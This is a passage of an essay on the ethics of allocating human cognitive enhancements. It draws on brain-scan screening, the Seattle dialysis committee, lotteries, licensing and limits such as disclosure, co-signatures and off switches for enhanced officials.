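Later experiments showed that people can beat brain scans too. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues scanned volunteers who were hiding their own date of birth. At first the scans identified all of them. When the volunteers learned to make tiny finger and toe movements at certain moments, accuracy fell to 33%. In 2010 an American judge refused to admit scans offered by Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud. One of his first two scans had suggested that he was lying, so the scanning company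 tested him a third time and got a result in his favor. Nobody seems to have shown since then that a brain scan can reliably screen people for honesty, let alone predict what they would do with new abilities.

Screening for a cruel character also produces false positives. The neuroscientist James Fallon was studying brain scans of murderers when he noticed that a scan from his own family, taken for a different project, looked like a psychopath's. The scan turned out to be his own, and he had no record of violence.

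An implant could record far more than an hour-long brain scan, but only after the operation, when it would be too late to reject the candidate. Today's implants also record mainly from areas that control movement, which are unlikely to reveal bad intentions.

The privacy objection would get stronger as the science improved. People can decline to answer a question, but they have little control over their brain signals, which might also reveal an illness or a sexual preference unrelated to the test. Althaus and Baumann accept that judging people by a scan instead of their actions is troubling, and that a government could falsely label its opponents psychopaths. They reply that people seeking top-secret clearances already let investigators question their former spouses and read their psychiatric records, because so much is at stake.

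That reply is reasonable while enhancement is a luxury, since anyone who objected to the scan could forgo the enhancement. The reply is weaker if a job depends on being enhanced. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, and its definition of a lie detector is probably broad enough to cover a brain scan used for that purpose. The Act doesn't apply to the government, so it wouldn't protect soldiers.

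## Who could legitimately decide who is enhanced?

Even a perfect test of character wouldn't give anyone the right to use it to decide who is enhanced. Somebody would still have to set the pass mark and hand out the places. The people they turned away could fairly ask who had put them in charge, and so could everyone else, since they would all have to live alongside the enhanced. No existing body has a convincing answer. The least bad arrangement is probably a public body that sets a low pass mark, hears appeals and then draws lots among those who pass, but it would still need some kind of agreement from people who never applied.

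### A good choice and a legitimate one

Suppose the head of a company gives the first hundred enhancements to his friends, and they all turn out to be wise and kind. He chose well, but other people had no reason to accept his right to choose, and they couldn't have stopped him if his friends had been awful. A legitimate decision can also turn out badly. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict, which we can accept as legitimate after a fair trial even if we think it was wrong.

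Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which is different from people merely believing that an institution has that right. To be legitimate, an institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights; it must do its job about as well as any feasible alternative would; and it must follow its own rules. They deliberately require less than full justice, because people who insisted on full justice would never agree to support any institution. They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but their criteria suit any new institution whose proper aims people disagree about.

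Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also want it to publish its reasons, along with information critics can use against it. Critics must be able to argue that it answers to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable to its biggest donors, but that doesn't guarantee a say to the people its rules affect. If an institution keeps refusing to provide information, we should presume it's illegitimate, just as a buyer should suspect a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

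The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a more practical test, "accountability for reasonableness", for health insurers and hospitals that have to ration care. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, they start from the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, lists their four conditions:

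- **Publicity:** anyone can find out what the institution decided and why.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people would accept that its reasons bear on the decision.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes the institution keep to the other three conditions.

A body that enhanced teachers because they would pass on what they learned would have a relevant reason, and someone who would have picked nurses could disagree without feeling cheated. Having voted for the government would not be a relevant reason for picking someone.

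### Who got dialysis in Seattle?

In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner invented a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in a patient's arm. It let doctors connect the patient to an artificial kidney without cutting into a new blood vessel each time. People whose kidneys had permanently failed could live for years instead of weeks, but there were very few machines, and treatment cost $15,000 a year.

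The county medical society asked seven local people to decide which patients would get dialysis. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described them in LIFE magazine: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They worked unpaid and kept their names secret. Doctors first ruled out patients who were medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and advised the committee to refuse children and anyone over 45. The doctors gave no other guidelines, and one of them said, "We really dumped it on them."

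The members decided to weigh each patient's age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation, including "future potential". They accepted only residents of Washington state, because its taxpayers had helped fund the research. That rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had to choose two of five patients. The banker suggested dropping a housewife from Walla Walla because her husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. The housewife on the committee said that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon saw a small businessman's active role in his church as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than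 a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

Christopher Blagg, a doctor who later ran the dialysis centre, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable patients it considered between 1962 and 1967. The rules about who could reach the committee probably excluded many more people than the roughly 20 it turned down. An enhancement programme could also hide most of its selection in its eligibility rules, for example by requiring applicants to live near one of three hospitals.

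### Why people condemned the committee

Critics said middle-class people were choosing people like themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, which interviewed the two surviving members three decades later, said middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being chosen. One of the two, the minister John Darrah, said the members hadn't been conscious of any bias, but a committee like theirs would naturally lean that way. A 1968 article in the UCLA Law Review said the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

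The committee failed all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. It met in secret, and nobody outside it enforced any standards. Many of its reasons, such as whether a patient went to church, had nothing to do with who needed treatment. It also had no appeal process. In 1963 an Asian-American patient whom the committee had rejected as too old came to a meeting with his lawyer, and the members were so shaken that they broke their own age limit of 45 and accepted him. This was humane, but other patients over 45 didn't know that challenging a rejection in this way might help.

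Blagg defends the committee by arguing that money and machines were short, so somebody had to choose. That was true, but the committee did not have to choose by net worth. A lottery among medically suitable patients would have needed no committee. Seattle's assumptions were not unusual. According to *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, a pioneer of dialysis in London thought it best suited people with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income.

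Wider access to dialysis ended the argument. Seattle residents raised money for machines. In 1964 the age limit excluded a 16-year-old girl, and an engineer who was friends with her father built her a machine to use at home, which led to cheaper treatment for others. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to nearly all Americans with kidney failure.

Where dialysis is still scarce, some doctors ration it more openly. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how doctors in South Africa's Western Cape drew up rules with patients, lawyers, ethicists and other laypeople. The provincial government adopted the rules, the public can read them, and patients can appeal. But social factors still carry some weight. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* reports that the committee at one Cape Town hospital relied on the referring doctor and a social worker for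 information, including an assessment of each patient's social circumstances. Such assessments could easily bring back judgements of social worth.

Enhancement differs from dialysis in two ways. Kidney patients who were refused dialysis died, while people refused enhancement would stay as they were, at least until everyone around them was enhanced. Enhancement might also make people dangerous to others, which dialysis in Seattle did not. If it did, character would be a relevant reason to refuse someone, as it wasn't for dialysis, though church attendance would still be poor evidence of character.

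### Price, need and company choice

The table applies the same tests to seven ways of choosing, assuming that each works about as well as we could realistically hope.

| Procedure | Relevant reasons? | Can outsiders check and appeal? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | No | They can see the price | The rich get a head start |
| Medical need | Yes, for patients | Mostly | Healthy people obtain a diagnosis |
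| Company choice | Some | Rarely | The company favours itself |
| State or military choice | Some | In some democracies | Rulers pick loyalists |
| Expert panel on character | Yes, if it can judge character | With difficulty | The panel picks people like itself |
| Lottery after a minimum screen | Yes | Yes | Some abusers get through |
| No release until all can have it | Yes | They can see the rule | Nobody benefits, or a rival breaks the rule |

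One advantage of allocating enhancements by price is that no official has to judge who deserves them. But the ability to pay doesn't show that someone needs an enhancement or would use it well. The lawyer in Seattle asked his colleagues what they would do if a very rich person offered to fund the whole programme in return for a place. He thought, plausibly, that accepting might save more lives, but the others wouldn't consider it. An enhancement company could similarly argue that early sales would pay for cheaper versions. This argument would be more convincing if the company had to spend the money that way. A waiting list wouldn't solve the problem. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports that some ethicists reject waiting lists because they favour well-off people and invite corruption.

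Medical need is a good way to choose who gets an implant while implants restore lost abilities. Doctors can check it, and paralysed patients usually have little power to abuse. But healthy people have no medical need for enhancement, so need can't help us choose between them. Choosing by need also gives them a reason to seem ill. In the American college admissions scandal of 2019, a consultant had advised rich parents to get their children diagnosed with learning disabilities so that they would get extra time in exams. People might similarly seek a diagnosis of mild memory loss to get an implant that treated it.

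Companies already restrict who can use dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

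This seems reasonable on relevance. Someone who can find a hole in a hospital's network can either repair it or break in, so it makes sense to ask what an applicant intends. It does worse on appeal and enforcement. OpenAI wrote the risk levels, decided that its model had reached one of them and chooses the testers, and there seems to be no independent body that a rejected security researcher could complain to. OpenAI's own staff also don't have to apply as outsiders do. An enhancement company would be in the same position, and would probably answer mainly to its investors, as the World Bank answers to its donors. Its mistakes would also be harder to correct than OpenAI's, since OpenAI can close a tester's account.

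### Eugenics and loyal subjects

Governments have a poor record of deciding whose abilities are worth having. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let institutions sterilise people whom officials considered "feebleminded". As the test case, officials chose Carrie Buck, a teenager who had become pregnant after what she said was a rape. Her lawyer, who had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, called no witnesses in her defence. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and a surgeon sterilised her that October. Her daughter, whom officials had judged abnormal as a baby, later made her school's honour roll. More than 60,000 other Americans were sterilised under similar laws.

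On paper, Buck had most of what Daniels and Sabin ask for. The state gave public reasons, and she had a hearing and an appeal that reached the Supreme Court. But the reasons were false and her appeal was a sham. Even an honest process would have violated what we now consider a basic human right, so the four conditions need to be combined with Buchanan and Keohane's minimum moral standard.

A government that enhanced selected citizens would be ranking people by their worth to the state, although giving some people abilities is much less cruel than sterilising the others. Singapore tried a mild form of such ranking in 1984, when it gave the children of university-educated mothers priority for school places and offered cash to poorly educated women who agreed to be sterilised. The policy was very unpopular. The ruling party lost votes at that year's election and dropped the school rule the next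 year.

Where voters can't punish a government, rulers would have a strong reason to choose loyal people for enhancement. Saddam Hussein filled key units of Iraq's Republican Guard with men from his home region and allied tribes. North Korea classifies families by their presumed loyalty, going back to what their ancestors did before and during the Korean War, and the classification affects who can go to university. A dictator who gave enhancements only to trusted families could make his regime more competent without making it less loyal. An army could select for loyalty without breaking any rule about consent, since loyal officers might volunteer gladly.

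Even a democratic government answers only to its own voters. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the consent of democratic states doesn't make an institution accountable to people elsewhere. If America enhanced a thousand intelligence officers after a fair vote in Congress, people in Brazil would have had no say. Brazil's government might start its own programme. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that countries might rush to build advanced AI if a rival were enhancing people without sharing the method.

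### Panels and lotteries

An expert panel that judged only character would at least be judging something relevant. But even if a psychologist knows which traits predict misconduct, that gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. The panel would also make many mistakes, because existing tests perform poorly. Rejected candidates would struggle to appeal, because nobody can prove that they wouldn't abuse a power they have never had. If the panel explained its reasons in detail, later candidates would learn what to say to be approved.

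A lottery avoids ranking people. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* argues that when the relevant reasons can't settle a choice, a lottery keeps irrelevant ones, such as sexism or a conflict of interest, from settling it. A screen would first exclude people for a few serious, checkable reasons, such as a recent conviction for violence or fraud, and the lottery would choose among the rest.

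Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, objects that we should usually give scarce treatment directly to the people with the strongest claims. *One and done?* adds that a lottery is fair only if everyone in it is equally deserving, and may otherwise hide a difficult choice. These are good objections to drawing lots between a dying patient and a mildly ill one, but they are weaker for enhancement, because no healthy person's life depends on it. Someone close to curing a disease might have a stronger claim, but if the organisers made exceptions for useful work, almost every ambitious applicant would say they were doing some.

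The organisers could also adjust the odds. *Lottery or Triage?* discusses weighted lotteries, which give people who are more deprived a better chance. Suppose 9,000 people from rich countries and 1,000 from poor ones pass the screen, and there are 1,000 places. An ordinary lottery would give people from poor countries about 100 places. If they had three tickets each and everyone else had one, they would get about 250.

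Outsiders can check a lottery more easily than a panel's opinion. In December 1969 the US government drew capsules containing birthdays from a jar to decide which young men to call up first for the Vietnam War. Officials hadn't mixed the capsules properly, so men born late in the year tended to be called earlier. Because the results were public, statisticians soon noticed the bias, and the government improved its method for the next draw. If a committee had shown the same bias, probably nobody would have found out.

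### Should everyone wait?

A company could instead hold back an enhancement until everyone could have it. That would prevent anyone from getting a head start, but it would also delay the benefits for everyone, so it would fail Buchanan and Keohane's comparison with feasible alternatives unless the head start was very dangerous. If the enhancement required brain surgery, the wait could last for generations. Giving billions of people a device that no small group had tried first would also be reckless. And a single country that refused to wait could take the whole head start for itself.

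In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), Buchanan, Keohane and the lawyer Tony Cole proposed a less drastic solution, a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation that would reward companies for spreading valuable inventions quickly. If a patent holder kept an invention from spreading, the institute could let other companies make it and compensate the owner. Some people could then get an invention first without everyone else having to wait decades for it.

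This would help if patents kept the price high, but it wouldn't fix a shortage of neurosurgeons, and powerful countries would have to accept its authority over their most valuable companies. Whether an enhancement should spread quickly also depends on how dangerous it is. If 2% of users would abuse an enhancement, a million users would include 20,000 abusers. This might be tolerable if the other 980,000 could stop them, but not if one abuser could do irreversible damage before anyone reacted.

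### The case against choosing anyone

Benson-Tilsen doesn't want anyone to select the morally best candidates for enhancement. He calls restricted access "largely infeasible" and ethically very fraught. He thinks someone who invented a powerful enhancement would have a strong duty to share it, though not necessarily at once. Keeping it for a chosen group would also cause justified conflict, because a member of society in good standing doesn't do that. The duty to share is stronger for embryo selection, because parents already use it to protect their children from disease.

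The right to control one's own body supports him. People can get tattoos, refuse medicine and climb Everest without showing a committee that they have good character. If an implant only helped someone remember names, it would be insulting and useless for a committee to refuse it. People might also distrust any gatekeeper, given what happened to Carrie Buck.

But open access doesn't determine who goes first. Benson-Tilsen himself expects equal access only after the expensive early stages of development. If a company can make only a thousand implants in the first year, it will choose the recipients itself or allocate the implants by price, unless someone sets another method. Benson-Tilsen's claim about feasibility also depends on the technology, since surgical implants would be easier to restrict than cheap headsets. A commenter on his essay suggests that researchers might take embryo work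 to a small country with a hands-off government, such as Singapore or Costa Rica.

Liberty is also a weaker argument when other people could get hurt. In *Licensing Parents* (1980), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette argued that society may require a licence for an activity if it can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and we have a reasonably reliable test for that competence. We license drivers and doctors for these reasons. He thought raising children met all three conditions, and pointed out that we already investigate people who want to adopt. He wanted to exclude only very bad parents, not to select the best ones.

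A large enhancement would probably meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third for now because nobody has a reliable test of who would abuse it. LaFollette would reply that no licensing system is perfect and that we accept some mistakes to protect children. That reply would be stronger if enhancement licences were easy to get and refusals were temporary. Being refused an enhancement is also a much smaller loss than being refused a child, so his argument may work better for enhancement than for parenting if someone develops a decent test.

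Another advantage of a licence over a competition is that everyone who passes can have one. While supplies are short, a lottery can decide which licensed people go first. The lottery can end once supplies grow, and the licence can stay if it still seems necessary. This would accept much of Benson-Tilsen's case for open access while keeping some control over who gets a dangerous ability.

### Whose consent counts?

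The main question in medical ethics is whether the patient consents. Suppose a thousand volunteers each accept a 1% risk of dying in surgery, so about ten of them will probably die. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that someone in the group will cause a disaster that kills a hundred million people. The expected number of deaths among outsiders, who did not consent, is then 100, ten times the number among the volunteers.

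Ethics boards might not be able to consider the danger an enhancement trial could pose to outsiders. Under American federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. The rule is sensible for most research, since a board could otherwise block any study whose political implications it disliked. But participants in an enhancement trial could endanger outsiders directly, and it isn't clear that a board would have to weigh that.

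Outsiders can't each have a veto, because at least one person in eight billion would always say no. Driving doesn't require unanimous consent either. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians under rules that pedestrians helped to choose, and most pedestrians benefit from cars. Outsiders would have similar reasons to accept enhancement if they had a real say in the rules, expected to benefit, and could get compensation for harm. Without these conditions, Benson-Tilsen suggests, people who weren't enhanced might lose faith in their own future and in their influence over it.

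Laypeople can make decisions like this better than the Seattle committee did. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moving genes between organisms, which some scientists considered dangerous. The city council paused the riskier experiments and appointed a citizens' board, whose members included a nun who worked at a hospital and a man who ran a heating-oil business. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. In early 1977 it recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards, and the council made those safeguards law. Unlike the Seattle committee, the board's members gave their names and reasons, and they proposed rules for everyone instead of choosing between individuals.

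But Cambridge could decide only for itself, while a large enhancement might affect people everywhere. The nearest thing to a worldwide decision so far is UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which its member states negotiated "word by word". According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law firm's summary, it advises governments to prohibit pressure on people to enhance themselves, ban uses that undermine human dignity, personal identity or equal opportunity, and issue guidance on which uses are acceptable.

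The ban on pressure would help employees and soldiers. The clause on equal opportunity could matter even more, because a strict government might use it to forbid any enhancement that only a thousand people could get, while a relaxed one might accept a fair lottery. The recommendation isn't binding (UN News, 2025), so each government can decide for itself. Many of the governments that adopted it don't let their people vote them out, so their agreement is weak evidence that those people consent.

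## Could limits on enhanced people replace judgement of their character?

Limits on enhanced people can't fully replace judgement of their character. They are appealing because tests of character are poor and nobody has a clear right to pick the best people. A bank doesn't need every cashier to be honest, because it counts the tills each night and keeps most of its money in a vault that no cashier can open alone. Similar limits on enhanced people would probably prevent many crude abuses. But they would do much less about someone who gained power slowly and legally, and they would work only if trustworthy people enforced them.

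### Telling people who is enhanced

The mildest limit is a duty to disclose an enhancement. Garasic and Lavazza (2016), in *Moral and social reasons to acknowledge the use of cognitive enhancers*, defend this duty for drugs such as Ritalin and think their argument probably extends to implants. In one invented case, Sumeet secretly takes Ritalin to pass the tests for a job as an ambulance driver, then keeps taking it at work. He runs out of the drug on the night of a terrorist attack, reacts slowly and takes a wrong turn. His colleagues can't allow for this because they don't know he takes it. Garasic and Lavazza would let people like Sumeet use the drug but require them to tell examiners, employers and supervisors, who could run surprise tests and dismiss anyone who hid their use.

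They wouldn't tell the public, to protect privacy. That might work for an ambulance driver, but a minister answers to voters, so people with political power would have to disclose their enhancements publicly. Politicians in many countries already declare their financial interests publicly. When Britain's House of Commons set up its register in the 1970s, the MP Enoch Powell refused to fill it in, and the House never punished him. A register of enhancements would need a penalty for failing to declare them and a way to detect a headband worn only at home. Hostile people could also use the register to choose whom to attack.

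### Rivals in the first cohort

Organisers could draw the first cohort from countries, companies and political parties that distrust each other. Unenhanced people might find an enhanced person's work hard to follow, but an enhanced rival could follow it and would have a reason to report anything suspicious. Many countries use rivalry this way at elections, when each party sends observers to watch the count. The observers needn't be especially honest, as long as they want to catch the other side cheating.

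But rivals sometimes gain more by cooperating. The Roman republic elected two consuls each year, and each could block the other. In 59 BC Julius Caesar's fellow consul, Bibulus, tried to stop his land law, and a crowd drove Bibulus out of the Forum. He spent much of the year at home, issuing objections that Caesar ignored. Caesar could do this partly because he had formed a private alliance with Pompey and Crassus, who had been rivals for years. Enhanced people from hostile countries would share at least one interest in getting rid of the limits on them.

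### Raising ability in stages

Doctors could raise people's abilities a little, then wait a year and look for problems before going further. Drug researchers similarly start with small doses. They learned to be more careful about timing after March 2006, when a team in London gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within little more than an hour. All six ended up in intensive care. If the team had waited to see how the first man reacted, the other five would probably have escaped harm. British experts then recommended longer gaps between doses for the first volunteers.

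A pause would be good at revealing side effects, and friends might notice if someone had become cruel or reckless. It would be worse at revealing rare abuse, because a small first group might not include anyone who would commit it. Someone planning years ahead would also behave well until the last increase, particularly if getting it depended on good behaviour.

### Closed offices and second signatures

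A law could bar enhanced people from certain positions, such as head of government, commander of the armed forces or head of the agency that licenses enhancements. Since 1947, American law has barred recently serving military officers from becoming defence secretary, to keep civilians in charge of the armed forces. Congress made exceptions for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. Each exception may have been sensible, but legislators are most likely to make one for an unusually able candidate, which every enhanced candidate might be.

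People can also exercise power without holding the office. In 2008 the Russian constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term as president. His ally Dmitry Medvedev took the job, Putin became prime minister and kept much of his power, and four years later he was president again. An enhanced person barred from office might keep power by advising whoever held it, without needing a title.

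Enhanced people could also hold important jobs but need a second person's approval for the most dangerous acts, as the two-person rule requires for nuclear weapons. Similarly, ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, can use one of the internet's master keys only when at least three of seven trusted volunteers attend a ceremony and unlock the equipment. The same method could protect large transfers of money or changes to a powerful AI system.

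Requiring co-signers for dangerous acts works when everyone knows in advance which acts those are and each co-signer can judge what they are approving. An ordinary co-signer might approve whatever a much cleverer colleague recommended. An enhanced co-signer would understand more, but might belong to the same close community as the person asking for approval. Requiring one ordinary and one enhanced co-signer, from different institutions, seems safer than requiring two of either kind.

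### Updates and the off switch

None of these limits would help much if the maker of the implants could alter a thousand users overnight. An independent body could inspect each software update first, as Nevada's gambling regulator does for slot machines. But in the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer for the regulator, rigged some machines to pay out when someone inserted coins in a particular order. Two inspectors in different countries would be harder to corrupt than one, but they would take longer to approve an urgent repair. An AI model is also much harder to inspect than a slot machine, and both inspectors could miss a slight bias in favour of the maker.

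Finally, users could have a right to have their device switched off, or a duty to allow it. The right is easy to defend. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* discusses "cognitive liberty", which covers both the freedom to alter one's mind with technology and the freedom to refuse. Patients can already refuse further treatment, including by having a pacemaker turned off. To make the right useful, regulators would have to require makers to design a safe way to stop the device. A duty is much harder to defend because it conflicts with the freedom to use the technology.

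### An official who breaks no rules

Suppose a finance ministry employs an enhanced official, Marta, who has declared her implant. She reads every file, answers questions within minutes and is usually right, so colleagues begin to consult her before deciding anything. At first her opinion settles 2% of the ministry's important decisions. If that share grows by a tenth each month, it will reach 6% after a year, 20% after two years and 62% after three. She takes no bribes, tells no lies and the minister still signs everything, but by the third year nobody else can put together a budget.

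Marta may have excellent intentions, but if she doesn't, she will be very hard to replace by the time anyone finds out. The table shows how each limit would affect her.

| Limit | Would it reveal her influence? | Could anyone use it to stop her? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Partly; people know about the implant | No |
| Rivals in the cohort | Probably, if one works nearby | No, a rival can only warn people |
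| Staged increases | Only if reviewers measure influence | They could refuse the next increase |
| Closed offices | No, her post is too junior | No |
| Second signatures | No, the minister already signs | Only one decision at a time |
| Inspection of updates | No, the software works properly | No |
| Switching off | No | Yes, but she has done nothing wrong |

An enhanced rival would probably notice first, but would have no power to act. A court with the power to order the device switched off would have no grounds to do so, because Marta hasn't broken any rules. To stop her, somebody would need the authority to act because of her influence alone.

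Citizens of ancient Athens could vote once a year to hold an ostracism, in which each man scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery. If enough people took part, the man with the most votes had to leave the city for ten years. He kept his property, and nobody had to accuse him of a crime. Aristotle explains in *Politics* that democracies banished people who had become too powerful through wealth, friends or other political influence. He saw some justice in this, but complained that factions had used it against their opponents. Archaeologists have since found evidence of organised campaigns, including 190 pieces from one well that bear the name of the politician Themistocles, apparently written by only 14 people.

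A yearly vote on enhanced officials would have the same fault, and Marta might be better than anyone at organising the votes. Aristotle thought it better to design the state so that it never needed ostracism. The ministry could move all its senior advisers to new posts every two years, much as American firms that audit public companies must replace the partner in charge every five years. If Marta had to start again from 2% each time, her share would never rise much above 20%. The ministry could also have other staff prepare every third budget without her.

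These rules would apply to everyone, so nobody would have to prove that Marta was dangerous. But the ministry would lose some of her best work, and her old colleagues might keep calling her after she moved. Ordinary rules about jobs seem more useful against slow, lawful growth in influence than most of the special limits on enhanced people.

### Is it fair to limit a whole group?

A law that restricts people because they have an implant treats them as suspects before they have done anything. Until 1829 Britain kept Catholics out of Parliament, largely because many Protestants thought they would obey the Pope. People might suspect that an enhanced politician would obey the implant's maker. That suspicion would have a better basis than the one about Catholics, since investigators could check whether the maker could alter the device, but most of the people affected might still be innocent. A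 carelessly written law would also restrict patients like Noland Arbaugh.

Barring enhanced people from office could create the danger it was meant to prevent. They would have less reason to support the political system, and might develop the hostility that *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns of.

In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) describes several ways enhancement could harm other people. For example, enhanced people might become so different in ability that they could no longer sympathise with everyone else. But he doesn't think these harms settle the matter, because enhanced people might also help others by speeding up science, and going without enhancement has its own risks. Limits on enhanced people could also do both good and harm. Keeping Marta out of the ministry might prevent an abuse, but it might also lead to a worse response to the next financial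 crisis.

Douglas also argues that not every harm to a competitor is a reason to stop someone. He imagines a student who can't afford the latest textbook and takes an enhancing drug. Her classmates lose some of their lead, but that lead was probably unfair. So outperforming her colleagues isn't enough to justify restricting Marta. The better reason is that other people can no longer check or replace her.

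### Can a court turn off part of a person?

For some users, losing the device would be like losing a tool. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper, compares this to replacing a faulty keyboard, but says the comparison fails once a person experiences the device as part of their body. Existing research gives little guidance on what to do in that case. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of research on removing neural implants, found that only 12% of the studies dealt with the patient's autonomy and only seven discussed identity.

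Courts are reluctant to force surgery. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the US Supreme Court refused to let Virginia operate on a robbery suspect to recover a bullet from his chest. The judges weighed the intrusion against the state's need for the bullet, which was weak because prosecutors had other evidence. They didn't rule out forced surgery in every case. A court might find it easier to order a device switched off, because that requires no surgery. But an enhanced person might then lose the ability to follow their own recent work, which is a greater loss than a bullet.

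*Neuroethics beyond Normal* calls reversibility "the core problem, not the easy answer", because enhanced people may not cooperate. Even someone who had agreed to an off switch beforehand could hide or disable it. A forced shutdown seems defensible only in an emergency or after serious wrongdoing, and a court should first consider returning the device to an earlier, weaker setting. Neither the maker nor the government should control the switch alone, because a president who could turn off an opposition leader's device would be more dangerous than most enhanced people.

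### Who may restrict whom?

Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Wikler on the opposite possibility, that enhanced people might restrict everyone else. Some people with mild intellectual disabilities manage well on a farm but not in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Society then takes away some of their rights to protect them. Wikler concludes that if most people became far more intelligent and arranged the world to suit themselves, they could justly do the same to the rest of us.

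*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict people of normal ability. One way to defend this is to treat competence as a threshold, so that someone far above it has no more right to run their own life than someone just over it. For example, an adult who can understand a contract may sign it, even if a lawyer would understand it better.

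The threshold that prevents enhanced people from restricting the rest of us for being slower also prevents us from restricting them merely for being cleverer. We could still restrict them to protect ourselves from a particular danger, but we would need evidence of that danger, and our justification would be different from Wikler's.

Enhanced people might get around any rules we wrote. Aristotle thought it ridiculous to make laws for people of outstanding virtue and political ability, and concluded that everyone should gladly obey such people. But an implant might provide the ability without the virtue, which is a reason to keep the laws. Simple rules would be the hardest to evade. For example, "leave this post after two years" has fewer loopholes than "do not acquire undue influence".

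Wikler's argument also shows how the threshold could move. Enhanced officials could, perhaps for good reasons, write tax laws and budgets that only enhanced people understood. Ordinary voters would then have much less say, even though they could still vote. A rule could require officials to justify each major decision in a way that an unenhanced auditor could check with ordinary AI tools. Marta would have to explain her budget to people slower than herself, and the ministry would have to reject any part they couldn't follow, even if she was right.
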